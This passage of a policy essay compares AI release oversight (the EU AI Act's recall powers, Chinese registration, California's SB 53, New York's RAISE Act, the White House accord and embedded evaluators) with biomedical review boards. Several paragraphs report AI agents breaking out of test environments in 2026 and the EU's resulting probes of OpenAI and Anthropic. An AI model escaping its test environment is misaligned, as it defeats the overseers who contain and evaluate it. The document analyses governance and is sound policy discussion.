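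A public computing program could easily require review as a condition of access, because applicants already submit proposals and the computers are valuable to people who cannot afford their own. The condition would apply mostly to university researchers, who build few of the largest models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and its founders could include this condition from the start.

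Government contracts reach the companies themselves. Federal guidance from April 2025 tells agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to stop using systems that fall short, but it restricts the agencies, and developers can still sell the model to everyone else. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. That order puts a condition on the developer's product, but it concerns political bias and has little to do with whether a model could help someone attack a hospital's computers.

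A large customer may also want fewer precautions. In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The NIH could make universities follow safety rules partly because it wanted those rules. Government purchasing would not be a dependable substitute for grants if the government used it for other ends.

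### What the European Commission can order

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that sell AI in Europe, whether or not they have ever had a grant. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office is meant to use its powers in stages. It can demand documents about how a developer trained and tested a model. If these are insufficient, or if its panel of scientists raises an alarm, it can evaluate the model through an API or the source code, or appoint experts to do so. Under *Article 93* (European Commission), it may then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can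 make them binding.

The article uses the word "request", but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that Alphabet's maximum fine would exceed €9 billion. American medical schools stood to lose much less when their grants were suspended.

Developers do not have to wait for the Commission's approval to release a model, although headlines have sometimes made these powers sound like a licensing system. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. It may sometimes have time to do so, because a developer must notify it soon after learning that a model will pass the Act's size threshold. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also promise to submit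 a risk report by the time they put a model on the market. But the Commission has to notice a problem and act, whereas a study cannot begin until an IRB approves it.

McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission announced a new enforcement team of 38 people two days before its powers began. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030 and warns that few independent experts are qualified to test the most advanced models.

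The AI Office first used its investigatory powers in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it questioned developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and sent separate questions to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, gives 24 August. Mätzler adds that the AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The office may need these channels, because inspectors rarely found the breaches in American biomedicine.

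### The first test of the EU's powers

After the summer's break-ins by AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". It had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with particular incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for detailed information because it found what they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

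The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests, so specialists quoted in the coverage doubted that the Commission had a case. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reported in October that lawyers contested the Act's reach. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the European market.

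On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its unnamed sources said that the break-ins might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which could be a way around the exemption. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, so proceedings would also strain relations with the United States.

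About five months after the first break-in, the Commission had still not formally opened a case. American officials suspended most research at Johns Hopkins within seven weeks of a volunteer's death, but they had worked with the university for years and knew which rules applied. The Commission was handling a first case under a new law, which is bound to be slower.

A recall could work well for a model behind an API but would achieve much less with open weights, because people in Europe could keep their copies or download new ones from a site abroad.

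GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations to train, and OPT-175B and BLOOM were of similar size. That is about one thirtieth of the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so a developer releasing one of them today would probably avoid the heaviest duties. But the text of Article 93 does not limit the power to ask for a withdrawal to the largest models.

Since 2 December 2026 nobody may sell or use in the EU an AI system that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The ban resembles the Asilomar organisers' list of experiments that nobody should do yet, in that no board weighs each case. A general-purpose image model that can be misused in this way is harder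 to classify, and the Commission was taking comments on draft guidelines until January 2027.

### Italy in 2023 and registration in China

Italy had already stopped a language model without a law on AI. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. ChatGPT returned about a month later, after OpenAI had added privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data and an age check. As with the Dutch export licence for the bird flu paper, officials used a binding power from a law written for another purpose. Under that law they could demand an age check, but they had no basis for asking whether ChatGPT made fraud easier.

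China has gone furthest towards approval before release. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if the service could shape public opinion. Officials have published lists of hundreds of registered services. The rules leave out research and products that the public cannot use, so they apply to release rather than development. They also seem to restrict public services more than the publication of model weights, since Chinese companies have published the weights of many models.

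The assessment covers political content as well as safety, including whether a model's answers undermine the state. A reviewer who can refuse a release can do so for bad reasons, a danger that American law on prior restraint guards against. The Chinese case shows that a government can review large numbers of language models before release, but it is poor evidence that such a review makes them safer.

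### Laws that require a report

American states have mostly chosen disclosure. California's law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, over 300 times as many as GPT-3, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it;
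- publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, including the results of their risk assessments and the part that outside evaluators played;
- report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger;
- refrain from punishing employees who report serious dangers.

The most interesting duty is that a developer must follow its own framework. The developer still writes the rules and can change them if it publishes the change and the reason, but California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for companies of this size. The state has in effect made a company's promises enforceable, as the NIH did with the biologists' promises after Asilomar. But the NIH wrote the rules for everyone, whereas each AI developer chooses how much to promise.

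Other California laws that took effect at the same time require developers to publish a summary of their training data and operators of companion chatbots to plan for users who talk about suicide, but neither sets up a review of a model.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to register from November 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The final law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

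In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In both states, the legislature passed a rule that could have blocked a release, and the governor kept it from becoming law. The developers' lobbying surely played a part, though Newsom also objected, fairly, that a test based on model size could miss dangerous small models.

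Illinois has passed a law requiring audits, the other half of the vetoed bill. An auditor can find out whether a company does what it says, which readers of a published report cannot. An audit is less useful for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release if the auditor can only compare the company's conduct with the company's own framework. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, audits also have the same problem as commercial IRBs.

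Published reports are also limited by the tests behind them. Most evaluations compare one model with another, which shows little about how much a model would help a criminal, so a careful official could read an accurate report and still not know whether the state should worry.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered too onerous. Conditions on federal funding had also made universities set up IRBs, but here the government was using them to discourage regulation.

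### The White House accord and the developers' promises

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (September 2026), but it has no legal force. In early October he chose Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (October 2026).

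The nearest biomedical parallel is the NIH's voluntary scheme of 1980, which gave companies detailed existing rules and an agency that knew how to apply them. The accord calls for an auditor but has no comparable rules to audit against. Both followed a period when companies feared legislation, and a voluntary agreement can be an easy way to avoid it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have made a more demanding promise, to place outside evaluators inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this for AI companies in an essay of 12 September and committed Anthropic to it whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026).

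Evaluators who work inside a company could see a model before its release and perhaps watch the tests. The break-ins suggest that they are needed at that stage. Their presence would partly solve the problem that federal officials had at Johns Hopkins, where the paperwork did not show how the boards really worked. But each company's terms would determine whether the evaluators could tell the public what they saw or effectively object to a release, and the company could end the arrangement. Neither pledge has yet led to a public case in which an embedded evaluator disagreed with a developer.

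Breaking a public promise can have consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a developer that announced an outside auditor and never hired one could face a case. The case would be about the deception, so a company that openly cancelled its promise would probably be safe.

### Which of these can stop a release

| Measure | Who has to comply | When it applies | What can happen to those who don't | Can it stop a release? |
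|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's ESR | Applicants for certain Stanford grants | Before payment | No grant | No, but it can stop a project that needs the money |
| Conference ethics review | Authors who submit a paper | After the research | Rejection | No |
| NAIRR pilot | Users of its computers | Before the computing | Loss of access | No known condition on releases |
| EU AI Act | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU | Mostly once the model is on the market | Fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | It can restrict or withdraw a model after release |
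| Chinese registration | Companies offering certain services to the Chinese public | Before launch | Removal of the service, among other penalties | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | By the time of release | Up to $1 million per violation | No, it requires reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | From January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No, it requires reports |
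| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Continuously | Embarrassment | Only if a company decides to |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promise | Possibly before release | Embarrassment | Only if a company decides to |

A law that only requires reports can still delay a release. A developer that must publish its risk assessment by release day has to do the assessment first, and the company's lawyers may not want to admit a serious danger in a document that an injured person could later bring to court. An employee who knows the document is false has somewhere to report it. None of this would stop a company that honestly but wrongly judged its model safe, which is where an IRB's separate judgement is supposed to help.
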